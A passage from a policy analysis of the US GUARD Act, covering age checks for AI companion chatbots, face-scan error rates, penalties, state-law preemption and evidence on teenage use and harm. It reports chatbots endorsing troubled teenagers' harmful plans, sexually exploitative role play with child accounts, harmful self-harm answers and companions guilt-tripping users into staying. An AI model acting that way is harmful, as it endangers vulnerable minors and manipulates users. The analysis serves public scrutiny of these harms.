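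An age check that consists "solely" of a typed birth date or a box marked "I am over 18" would not be enough, though a company could ask for a birth date before a real check. A company could not treat a boy as an adult just because his mother, whose age has been verified, uses the same tablet or internet connection.

The introduced text described an age check as a method "authenticated to relate to a user". The amendment dropped those words, but the check must still show whether "the user" is an adult. A photo of an adult's license doesn't show that, because the license could belong to someone else in the house.

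### Whether a face scan or a prediction from behavior would qualify

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age from a photograph or video frame without identifying the person (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining facial age estimation*). The bill doesn't mention it, so it would have to qualify under the catch-all provision.

The better argument is that "any other" method includes face scans. The wording is broad, and if it covered only ID it would add very little, because the first item on the list already accepts documents that no government issued. The amendment also removed a requirement that other methods work "reliably and accurately", and reasonable certainty is an easier standard for an estimate to meet. An opponent could point out that all four named methods depend on identification that someone has checked. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only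 things similar to the items before it, which would leave face scans out.

The scan's effect would depend heavily on how the company uses it. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a testing body, ran a trial of age checks funded by the Australian government. Its report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), calls it "a fundamental misunderstanding" to expect estimation to enforce an exact age limit without either tolerating errors or adding a buffer. With a buffer, the system admits only people who look several years older than the limit and sends everyone else to another check.

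A scan with a wide buffer, backed by an ID check, would probably satisfy the bill, but one that admitted everyone it estimated to be 18 or older would be hard to defend. The Australian report also warns that estimation may not suit legally sensitive uses that require definite proof of age, but the GUARD Act doesn't require it.

Predicting age from behavior is a weaker candidate. OpenAI already estimates whether ChatGPT users are minors. The Australian report puts predictions from behavioral patterns, transaction history or metadata in a separate category, age inference. The GUARD Act requires verification when a person creates an account, before the company has any conversations to analyze. The company would have a history for existing accounts, but a 17-year-old's messages can look much like an 18-year-old's. Prediction would be more useful between formal checks, for flagging accounts that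 seem to belong to children.

### How often face scans get ages wrong

The most detailed accuracy figures come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran companies' algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Their August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

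Vendors tend to advertise the average error. Rijo gives NIST's figure as 3.08 years, and the Australian trial found averages of 1.3 to 1.5 years for the best systems in controlled conditions. This figure is of little use for judging a ban for minors, because it doesn't show how many 16-year-olds the software takes for 25. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also tested a challenge age. With a challenge age of 25, the system admits people who look 25 or older and sends the rest to a second check. It can err by admitting a minor or by sending an adult to the second check.

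At a challenge age of 25, the best algorithms admitted about 0.3% of minors and the worst admitted 29%. These averages give less weight to younger children, on the assumption that they are less likely to try. Results were worse for 17-year-olds, with even the best algorithm admitting 1.9%.

NIST published newer results on 15 May 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that an algorithm from the German company Dermalog wrongly admitted 1.7% of minors at a challenge age of 25, the lowest rate in the update. The figure from the year before was 0.3%, but the new one probably describes a harder group, such as 17-year-olds, rather than worse software. In the same update, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly failed 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men.

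No single product is best for everyone. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the challenge age, the people tested and the image resolution. Error rates also differ by sex and region of birth. Yoti is a British company that supplies face scans to many online services. At a challenge age of 25, its newest algorithm in the 2025 tables admitted 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 and 5.6% of girls the same age. Among 17-year-olds, it admitted 12% of girls born in East Asia and 0.6% of boys born in Eastern Europe.

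Age checks could be less accurate on a live phone camera than in these tests. Hanaoka and colleagues found that many algorithms made larger errors on webcam photos from border crossings than on office photos, and they did not test disguises, makeup or attempts to fool the camera. In July 2025, Discord users in Britain reported getting past the chat service's face scan with images of a video-game character.

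Users may also get past an age check by trying repeatedly. When the NIST researchers ran the algorithms on a one-minute video of a team member, the estimates changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and they tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. If a 17-year-old had an independent 6.7% chance of passing on each try, ten tries would give her about an even chance of getting in. The true figure is lower, because software that judges a face too young once will tend to do so again. The bill doesn't mention retries, but a provider would still be wise to limit them.

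### A service with a million accounts

Suppose a companion service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 80,000 (8%) belong to minors and 920,000 to adults. The service scans every user's face with the Yoti algorithm, which ranked in about the top third of NIST's 2025 list for keeping minors out. The table applies the error rates that Hanaoka and colleagues measured on immigration-office photos.

| Challenge age | Minors admitted | Adults who fail the scan |
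|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3,840 (4.8%) | 48,760 (5.3%) |
| 25 | 1,280 (1.6%) | 84,640 (9.2%) |
| 28 | 320 (0.4%) | 139,840 (15.2%) |
| 31 | 80 (0.1%) | 198,720 (21.6%) |

At a challenge age of 25, the scan would admit 1,280 minors. The service would also refuse 84,640 adults if it offered no second check. With a second check, it would refuse only adults who could not or would not complete it. If that was one in ten, 8,464 adults would lose their companion. Some of the 78,720 minors who failed the scan would also pass the second check with a relative's ID, and they are not included in the table.

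A different algorithm, from Regula, would admit only 240 minors at the same challenge age, but it would fail 115,920 adults.

The table probably understates the burden on adults, because NIST gave equal weight to every age from 18 to 71 and a companion service is likely to have younger users. At a challenge age of 25, the Yoti algorithm failed 91% of 18-year-olds, 84% of 19-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds. If 200,000 of the accounts were split equally among those three ages, about 167,000 users would fail the scan and then have to show ID.

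The number of minors admitted also depends on their ages. If all 80,000 were 17, the service would admit 5,360 of them. NIST's averages give equal weight to six regions of birth, which doesn't match the makeup of the American population.

The Australian trial found the same problem near an age limit. Biometric Update quotes its report as describing a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side, and concludes that a service for adults should probably set its buffer at 21. On the American figures, even a challenge age of 22 lets nearly 5% of minors through. Most systems in the Australian trial recognized at least 92% of adults at the 18+ limit when the estimated age was 19 or more, but that figure doesn't give the share of minors who passed.

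The Australian Government said the trial had assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and found age checks practical and achievable. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, said the description "private, efficient and effective" was aspirational and pointed to "significant gaps and margins of error". Both descriptions fit the trial's numbers, because a service can keep out nearly all minors with a face scan, but it would have to ask many adults for another proof of age.

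The bill leaves the Attorney General and the courts to decide whether 1,280 mistakes in 80,000 are compatible with "reasonable certainty." It could have set a maximum error rate. CaraComp's *Facial Age Estimation* (2026), a blog post from a face-recognition company, reports that a settlement involving Meta sets a limit of 3%. The Yoti algorithm would meet such a limit across all minors at a challenge age of 25 but fail it for 17-year-olds, so the bill would also need to specify whom the limit covers.

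### When the process "determines" that a user is a minor

The ban, a single sentence in section 6, requires a provider to keep a person off its companions "if the age verification process" determines that the person is a minor. But the process only has to find out whether a user is an adult. When someone fails a face scan set at 25, the company learns only that she looks younger than 25, as millions of adults do.

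Other parts of the bill fill most of this gap. The provider must classify each user as a minor or an adult, with no third category for people whose age it doesn't know. A provider could treat everyone who fails the age check as a minor, and section 6 would then apply to them. That would mislabel many adults, but nothing in the bill penalizes a provider for turning an adult away.

A person who never completes the age check could not use the companion either. An existing account would stay frozen. A new user would have to pass the check when creating an account, and nobody could use a companion without an account. A company that let a new user chat while her check was pending would break the account and verification rules, even though no process had determined that she was a minor.

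The gap is more serious for a minor who passes the age check. Suppose a 16-year-old gets in with his brother's license and then tells the companion about his sophomore geometry test. Read literally, section 6 does not require the company to remove him, because the process has determined that he is an adult and the section does not cover what the company learns in other ways. The company might have no duty to act until the next periodic check, whenever that is.

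The Attorney General could answer that a process isn't reasonable if it ignores a user who says he is in tenth grade, and that the company must re-verify accounts "to ensure compliance" with the Act. A court might well agree, but the Act would be clearer if it barred access for anyone the company has not verified as an adult and required a new check when the company has good reason to think a user is a minor.

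Under the same wording, a provider that ran a reasonable process but was fooled by a minor would not have broken section 6 by letting the minor in. The bill doesn't state this as a defense, so the provider would still have to show that its process was good enough. A company that ran no checks couldn't use this argument, because it would have violated the duty to verify ages.

### Sharing age data with an outside verifier

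Few companion chatbot companies would build their own ID scanner. The bill lets them hire an outside firm, but neither the company nor the firm may "share with, transfer to, or sell to, any other entity" the age-verification data. Read literally, this rule would prevent a company from sending a user's license to the firm hired to inspect it.

The literal reading also undermines the age-check methods the bill lists. A check based on a bank or app-store account works only if the bank or store tells the companion company something about the customer's age. If the bank counts as a third party that helps with verification, the no-sharing rule would apply to it too.

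A court would probably read the rule more narrowly, since Congress is unlikely to permit outside verifiers and also forbid what they do. In the meantime, a company could reduce the risk by sending users to the verifier's own page and receiving only a yes or no, so that it never holds the user's license. Even the "yes" might count as age-verification data, though. An exception for transfers needed to complete a check would remove that doubt.

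The rule has no exception for subpoenas or court orders either. That could become a problem, because divorce lawyers as well as the police would be interested in data about who uses a romantic chatbot. Biometric Update reported that the Australian trial had found some providers building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age. According to the trial, such tools could lead companies to collect and keep more data than they need.

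### No route for parents

A parent could not allow a child to use a companion. EFF argues that some families may have good reasons to want one, for example to help an isolated teenager practice social interaction or for harmless creative role play. It says these families would face "significant hurdles".

Age checks are a hurdle for adults, but a teenager identified as a minor could not use the companion at all. A parent passing the check would not give their child access, because each user needs their own account and the company may not treat a child as an adult because they share a parent's device.

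A mother could still pass the check herself and hand her phone to her son. The bill places duties on companies and has no penalty for parents or children. The company would have trouble noticing, and section 6 would not clearly apply, because the check had correctly identified the account holder as an adult. Families who don't mind breaking the service's rules could therefore get around the ban more easily than those who ask permission.

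### Privacy and access for adults

Age checks would make some adults give up information they would prefer to keep private. Padilla and the Cato Institute's Huddleston both raised this concern. EFF makes a similar argument about the amended bill. It also says that millions of Americans lack current government ID, accounts at major banks or stable access to the digital identity systems the bill relies on, and that others may stop using companions to protect their privacy.

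EFF objects that the accepted methods depend on a user's real-world identity. This is true of the four named methods but not necessarily of the catch-all. A face scan can estimate a user's age without the user's name, and the Australian trial found that most providers kept no biometric data. Two of the providers could run the analysis on the user's device.

This answers the objection for a 50-year-old, who would nearly always pass the scan. It helps a 19-year-old much less, because she would usually fail the scan and have to show something that identifies her. If she has no ID and no bank account, she may be unable to get access. The loss of privacy therefore falls mostly on young adults, and raising the challenge age to keep out more minors would increase it.

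The bill's data-security rules apply to both companies and their outside verifiers. They may collect only the minimum personal data they need, must protect it from unauthorized access and must encrypt it whenever they send it. They may keep it no longer than "reasonably necessary" to verify that a user is an adult or to comply with the Act.

The last rule is the most valuable, because thieves can't steal data that a company has deleted. But the bill sets no deadline for deletion, and a company could claim that it needs to keep license photos to prove that it ran its checks. The date, method and result of each check would usually be enough proof. Periodic re-verification would also require companies to collect sensitive data repeatedly, even if they deleted it each time.

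In October 2025, Discord disclosed that an attacker had compromised a customer-service contractor and might have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals over users' ages. Such appeals are common when a face scan gets an adult's age wrong, so a service that relies on scans would still accumulate ID photos.

The GUARD Act's rules would probably have covered Discord's contractor if it had been reviewing ages for a companion service. The bill would not have prevented the break-in. Prompt deletion would have left fewer photos to steal, but photos from appeals still awaiting a decision would have been exposed. To avoid that risk entirely, an adult would have to find a service that accepts a face scan and look old enough to pass it.

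## Penalties, enforcement and state law

The US Attorney General or a state could bring a civil suit against a provider that failed in these duties. The bill also creates two separate crimes based on what a chatbot does to minors, whether or not it is an AI companion.

| Route | Who brings the case | What it covers | Proof of intent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civil suit | US Attorney General | Disclosures by all AI chatbots; accounts, age checks and the ban for AI companions | None | $250,000 per violation, plus restitution and court orders |
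| State civil suit | A state's attorney general | Same | None | A court order |
| Criminal prosecution | Federal prosecutors | Sexual content, or inducement to suicide, self-injury or violence, involving minors and any AI chatbot | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Fine of $250,000 per offense |

### Civil suits by the US Attorney General

Section 7 of the U.S. Senate text lets the Attorney General sue over violations of section 5 (the account, age-check and disclosure duties) or section 6 (the ban). A federal court could order a violator to comply and to pay restitution, such as refunds of minors' subscriptions. It could also impose a penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation. The penalty applies to "any person" who violates those sections, so an age-verification firm that kept users' licenses too long could also owe it.

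The government would not have to prove that a company meant to break the law, or even that it was careless. Care would matter only indirectly, where the bill uses words such as "reasonable" in its age-check standard. A company that took legal advice and concluded that its AI tutor was not an AI companion would still be liable if a court later disagreed.

The bill has no exemption for small firms and no grace period for fixing a violation. A judge could choose a low penalty for an honest mistake, but the bill lists no factors to guide that choice. The Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal consumer protection law, requires courts to consider a company's culpability, its ability to pay and whether the penalty would put it out of business.

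Families could not sue under the Act, because the bill gives them no right to do so and the Supreme Court rarely infers one that Congress did not write. They could still bring negligence and product-liability claims under state law, and in many states a breach of a federal safety statute helps prove negligence. California's SB 243, by contrast, lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

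### A thousand accounts left unfrozen

If a small companion service has 1,000 accounts on the day the Act takes effect, fails to freeze them, and discovers the mistake 30 days later, its maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation.

| One violation is | Violations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failure to freeze | 1 | $250,000 |
| Each account | 1,000 | $250 million |
| Each account on each day | 30,000 | $7.5 billion |

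The bill does not define what counts as one violation. It provides only that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation", which is circular. Counting by account fits the text best, because the bill imposes the account freeze "with respect to each user account". Counting by day is the weakest reading, because the company must freeze the accounts on a single date and Congress has written daily penalties explicitly in other laws, including the Federal Trade Commission Act.

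The $250 million ceiling would apply even if all 1,000 users were adults, since the freeze covers every account. Judges are unlikely to impose anything close to that, and the Eighth Amendment forbids fines grossly disproportionate to the offense. But the ceiling affects settlement negotiations, and a small company could not survive paying even a fraction of it. The $32 million bid that won Character.AI's platform equals the maximum penalty for 128 violations.

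The same uncertainty applies to the disclosures made by general-purpose assistants. If a software error hid the AI notice in 10,000 conversations one afternoon, and each conversation counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

### What the states could enforce

A state attorney general could sue on behalf of the state's residents, in federal or state court, but only for an injunction. The injunction would not make the company pay for past violations, but a company that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court and could be fined. The bill does not require states to notify the federal government or get its permission, so a state could sue even if the Justice Department chose not to.

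States could not enforce the Act's two criminal provisions. If a general-purpose assistant urged a teenager to hurt himself, a state could use the Act only if the assistant had also violated a disclosure rule or counted as an AI companion.

States would have to rely on their own laws to seek money, as they already do. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that Florida had sued the company earlier that year, partly over allegations that a gunman sought ChatGPT's advice before a shooting at Florida State University.

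### The two crimes

The first crime concerns sexual content. A company would commit it by making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or erotically describes or simulates such conduct to them. The crime also covers giving minors certain sexual images. "Sexually explicit conduct" is defined by existing federal law, which covers sexual acts and the lewd display of genitals. Role-playing a first date with a 14-year-old would probably not meet that definition, though a chatbot that did so might well be an AI companion. Because a description must be erotic to count, a chatbot that answers a pupil's question about contraception should not be covered.

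The second crime applies if the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out homicide or imminent unlawful violence. Because all three verbs involve pushing the minor toward the act, a chatbot that supplied dangerous information on request without encouraging its use might fall outside the offense.

The bill does not define "knowing" or "reckless disregard", so courts would probably use their usual meanings in criminal law. A company acts knowingly if it is aware of the relevant facts, even if it doesn't know that they make its conduct illegal. It acts recklessly, rather than just carelessly, if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it.

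A prosecutor would have a strong case against a company that read 40 reports of its chatbot urging 15-year-olds to cut themselves and left the product unchanged. The case would be weak if the company had tested for this behavior, received one report of it and fixed the problem within days.

This standard could discourage testing, because a company that looks for failures will have records showing that it knew about them. Courts limit the advantage of not testing by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. A company that suspected a problem and ordered its staff not to investigate could not rely on its ignorance, but one that never thought to look might avoid liability.

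The company would also have to know, or recklessly disregard, that the chatbot was doing these things to minors. A service that accepts users from the age of 13 would find it hard to deny that some are minors. A companion provider that had properly checked a user's age could argue that it believed she was an adult, so good age checks would help it defend against both civil and criminal cases.

Neither crime carries a prison term. Federal law treats such offenses as infractions, the lowest category, unless Congress specifies otherwise. The GUARD Act sets a fine of up to $250,000 "per offense", but it is unclear what counts as one offense. The prohibited act is making the chatbot available, so a court might find only one offense even if the chatbot had harmed 50 children. Prosecutors might be able to seek a larger fine under a general sentencing law that allows up to twice the defendant's gain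 or twice the victims' financial loss. That law applies unless a statute specifically excludes it, and the GUARD Act does not.

### Whether large fines would shut minors out

EFF argues that penalties on this scale, combined with vague definitions, would lead companies to exclude minors from products that the bill does not ban. Companies would have an incentive to do this. A company risks a penalty if it wrongly admits a 16-year-old to an AI companion, but loses only a customer if it turns her away from an ordinary assistant. The same maximum applies to a two-person studio and to Google. A studio with 400 unfrozen accounts would face a ceiling of $100 million if each account counted as a violation, so it has more reason than Google to exclude minors from products that the bill does not ban.

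The sponsors do not appear to have answered the point about fines directly. Hawley and Britt responded to the broader complaint at the markup, saying that companies could still offer children suitable products and build in safeguards. The bill's findings add a reason for strong penalties, describing companions as simulating human interaction "without accountability".

The sponsors' answer does little to help the maker of a tutoring chatbot that remembers its pupils, because safeguards would not protect the company if a court classified the chatbot as a companion. Clearer definitions would address that problem better than lower fines, since even a $25,000 penalty is frightening to a company that can't tell whether it applies. EFF would prefer targeted enforcement against bad actors and privacy laws that protect everyone.

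### What the Attorney General could settle by regulation

The Attorney General could issue regulations needed to carry out sections 5 and 6. Violating a regulation would carry the same $250,000 penalty as violating the Act. But the regulations could not add requirements to the Act or cover AI systems outside its scope.

These limits make the definition of AI companion easier to narrow than to widen, because a narrower reading imposes no new duties. For example, a regulation that treated every named assistant as a "social entity" would extend the ban to new products, and their makers would argue that the Act never expressly authorized that.

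The same reasoning applies to age checks. The Attorney General could probably announce that a face scan with a stated buffer is good enough, as long as companies could still use other methods. A maximum error rate that every company had to meet would be more open to challenge.

A helpful regulation might not arrive before the Act takes effect. The bill permits regulations but does not require them or set a deadline, and federal agencies often need more than the 180 days they would have to issue one. Even a narrow regulation would not fully protect a company, because a state attorney general could still ask a court to read the Act more broadly.

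### State laws "at least as protective"

The bill would not prohibit or affect the enforcement of any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the Act. It provides no method for comparing two laws that protect users in different ways, which is the usual case.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws it compared require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The GUARD Act does not require one, so each of those state laws is more protective on that point, even if it lets minors use companion chatbots.

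California's SB 243 is a good test case because it regulates companion chatbots without banning them for minors. That makes it weaker than the GUARD Act on access, but it adds the crisis protocol, break reminders for minors and the right to sue. A court that compared the two laws as a whole could rule for or against preserving SB 243. If it compared them provision by provision, it would preserve the crisis protocol and the right to sue, but might find that the rules for minors fall short of the GUARD Act's.

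Those rules would not necessarily be void for falling short, because the clause protects stronger state laws without expressly voiding weaker ones. Under ordinary preemption rules, by which federal law displaces state law, a court would ask whether a company could obey both laws and whether the state law obstructed Congress's purpose. A company can exclude minors from its companions, as the GUARD Act would require, and still follow California's rules for minors who use its other chatbots. The homework tutor could be one of those chatbots, since California's definition is broader.

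As of early December 2026, no state appears to have enacted a flat ban like the GUARD Act's. Connecticut comes closest. From 1 January 2027, it forbids offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain interactions. These include any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, and offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions, according to Tobey and colleagues.

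Connecticut's law covers any AI model that simulates human conversation, so it could keep minors off a general-purpose assistant that the GUARD Act would leave open to them. But it would allow a talking toy bear that befriends a child and cannot engage in any of the listed interactions, while the GUARD Act would probably ban the bear. The state law is therefore not "at least as protective" on every point, but a company could comply with both laws by following the stricter rule for each product.

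New York's new law has its own requirements for age checks. An operator may offer the prohibited features only to users it has verified are adults. Until the state issues detailed rules, the New York State Senate text requires operators to offer more than one checking method. At least one must work without government ID or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. A face scan would satisfy New York, but a court might decide that it doesn't satisfy the GUARD Act. If so, the operator could use an outside verifier that inspects the user's ID and reports only that the user is an adult. New York also requires operators to delete age-check data immediately, unless they must keep it to comply with federal or state law.

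The state's civil penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, a tenth of the federal maximum, but its attorney general can also seek damages and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made much the same complaint about an earlier version of this law as EFF makes about the GUARD Act, arguing that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools.

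### Proposals to override state AI laws

The GUARD Act's clause would protect state laws only from the Act, so Congress could still override them in a separate statute. The case for doing so rests largely on the number of state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns that a patchwork would complicate compliance without giving children meaningful protection. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) finds more agreement among the laws that states have enacted, especially on disclosures and crisis protocols.

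Since December 2025, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws have come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. President Trump signed an order that month creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal law already displaces some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, though the task force could persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

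GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a draft federal bill in June that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is now the leading House bill. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state protections for minors, so most state laws on companion chatbots should remain in force.

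California's newest chatbot law could test that exception. Levy reports that the law, signed in September, requires developers to assess the risks their models pose to children and submit to an independent audit. A developer could argue that this is an audit requirement, which the FRONTIER Act would block, while California would argue that it is a protection for minors. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are revising the bill, so the answer may change before anyone has to decide. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one and preempting weaker ones. That would go further than the GUARD Act's clause, which does not expressly preempt weaker laws.

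Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September that would also override state AI laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that the bill would apply to the most advanced models and that no text was public. Its effect on companion laws would depend on that text. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible under the new Democratic majorities.

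If Congress passed both the GUARD Act and a broad override of state law with no exception for minors, the GUARD Act would remain in force because it is federal law. State attorneys general could still seek injunctions under it. But users could lose the crisis protocols and rights to sue that state laws provide, and the GUARD Act would not replace either.

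## Whether a ban is warranted: the evidence and the rival bills

The case for barring minors from AI companions depends on how many minors use them and how much harm the chatbots do. Several large surveys have measured use, but their results differ widely because they count different things. Research on harm is newer, and nearly all the controlled experiments have been on adults.

### How many minors use companions

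When Hawley introduced the bill, he said that more than 70% of American children were "now using these AI products". The number matches a finding in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily.

Hawley's version overstates this. The survey did not cover children under 13, and its 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion only once. The questionnaire also defined companions broadly, as digital friends or characters for personal conversation, and included assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them that way. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend could reasonably have answered yes.

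The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in September and October 2025. It found that 64% used AI chatbots of any kind, which is less than Common Sense Media's figure for companions alone. The terms must have meant different things in the two surveys, since companion users can't outnumber chatbot users. Pew also asked about particular products and purposes, and those percentages were much smaller.

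| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Same | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Pew, 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Use any AI chatbot | 64% |
| Pew, 2025 | Same | Use ChatGPT | 59% |
| Pew, 2025 | Same | Have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
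| Pew, 2025 | Same | Use Character.AI | 9% |
| McBain and colleagues, 2025 | 1,058 aged 12–21 | Have used generative AI for mental health advice | 13% |

In Common Sense Media's survey, 12% of teenagers said they had used companions for emotional or mental health support. Ryan McBain and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open*, found a similar 13% in a slightly older group. About one teenager in eight therefore seems to have confided in a chatbot, though the surveys don't show how often.

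Some surveys inflate the numbers by asking about other people. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, reported in October 2025 that 19% of high school students said they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with an AI. One student who had such a relationship and had ten friends in the sample could produce eleven positive answers.

None of these surveys used the GUARD Act's definition, and the number of minors the ban would affect depends on how courts read that definition. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If the ban covered only dedicated services, Pew's finding that 9% of teenagers use Character.AI suggests it would affect about 1.9 million of them, close to the 2.1 million minors' accounts in that company's bankruptcy. If ChatGPT counted as a companion, the ban would shut out more than 12 million.

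Another bill, Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, cites a Common Sense Media figure imprecisely. The findings in its introduced text give one third as the share of teenagers who have chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. The survey's 33% was a share of companion users, or about 24% of all teenagers.

### Tests with teenage accounts

Researchers have often tested chatbots by posing as teenagers. In 2025, two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults talk to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation.

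That result shows a child could easily have had such conversations on the service at the time. The testers chose the characters and steered the conversations, so the result doesn't measure how often real children had them. Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for minors.

Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, used a more controlled design in a 2025 study in *JMIR Mental Health*. Playing troubled teenagers, he proposed six bad ideas to each of ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. They endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. Because the study used ten chatbots and one tester, it gives only a rough idea of how often chatbots endorse such proposals.

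The most useful comparison for the GUARD Act is a 2025 study, also in *JAMA Network Open*, in which Ryan Brewster and colleagues presented 25 popular chatbots with simulated teenage crises such as suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time, compared with 22% for companions. This supports treating companions more strictly than other chatbots, as the bill does. But a company could correct poor crisis responses without excluding minors, so the finding supports a crisis-response rule at least as well as a ban.

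Assistants also fail such tests. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 53% of 1,200 requests about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The group wrote the requests to elicit dangerous answers, so the result is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary conversations. But it shows that a ban on companions would leave some of the danger in place.

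All of these tests describe products that companies have since updated, some of them several times.

### Loneliness and dependence

To learn whether companions make people lonelier, researchers have to follow users over time and, ideally, assign them to different chatbots at random. The closest match to the bill's concern is a set of experiments on 3,532 adults in Britain, published by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues in December 2025. The researchers varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed more signs of attachment and wanted more AI companionship in future. A month of regular use did not discernibly improve their mental or social well-being.

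This is good evidence that a warm manner can itself create attachment, because participants were randomly assigned to each version. The study did not find that a month of such conversations worsened people's mental health, and it did not include minors.

In a 2025 trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial could not show that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how long to talk.

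Lonely people may simply use chatbots more. In a 2024 paper, Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. They asked about AI in general, so companion chatbots might have a different effect.

Some studies found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reported that a session with a companion relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that over a week, people felt less lonely after sessions. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 credited the app with stopping them from attempting suicide, without being asked directly. These students were adults who had chosen to use Replika, and the survey had no comparison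 group.

De Freitas and colleagues also found reason to worry about how companies design companions. In about four in ten of the 1,200 goodbyes they examined on popular companion apps, the chatbot tried to keep the person talking, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments with adults, such replies made people stay much longer, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

### What lawsuits and case reports can show

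A lawsuit can produce evidence that researchers rarely get, including full chat logs and a company's internal messages. These can prove what a chatbot told a particular child and what the company knew. For example, Adam Raine's parents allege in their suit over his death that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide before he started using it.

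Even complete chat logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Many lawsuits also end before a court decides whether the chatbot caused the harm. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including Megan Garcia's, so no jury will rule on the cause of her son's death.

Case reports also don't show how often chatbots harm their users. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Suicide was a leading cause of death among American teenagers before chatbots existed, and millions of teenagers now use them, so some who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it played a part. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.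 That estimate gives an idea of how many vulnerable people confide in a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.

The cases are still strong evidence that this kind of failure can happen, and a legislature can act before anyone has measured a death rate. They are weaker evidence for banning companion chatbots in particular, since Raine used a general-purpose assistant.

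### Whether the relationship itself does harm

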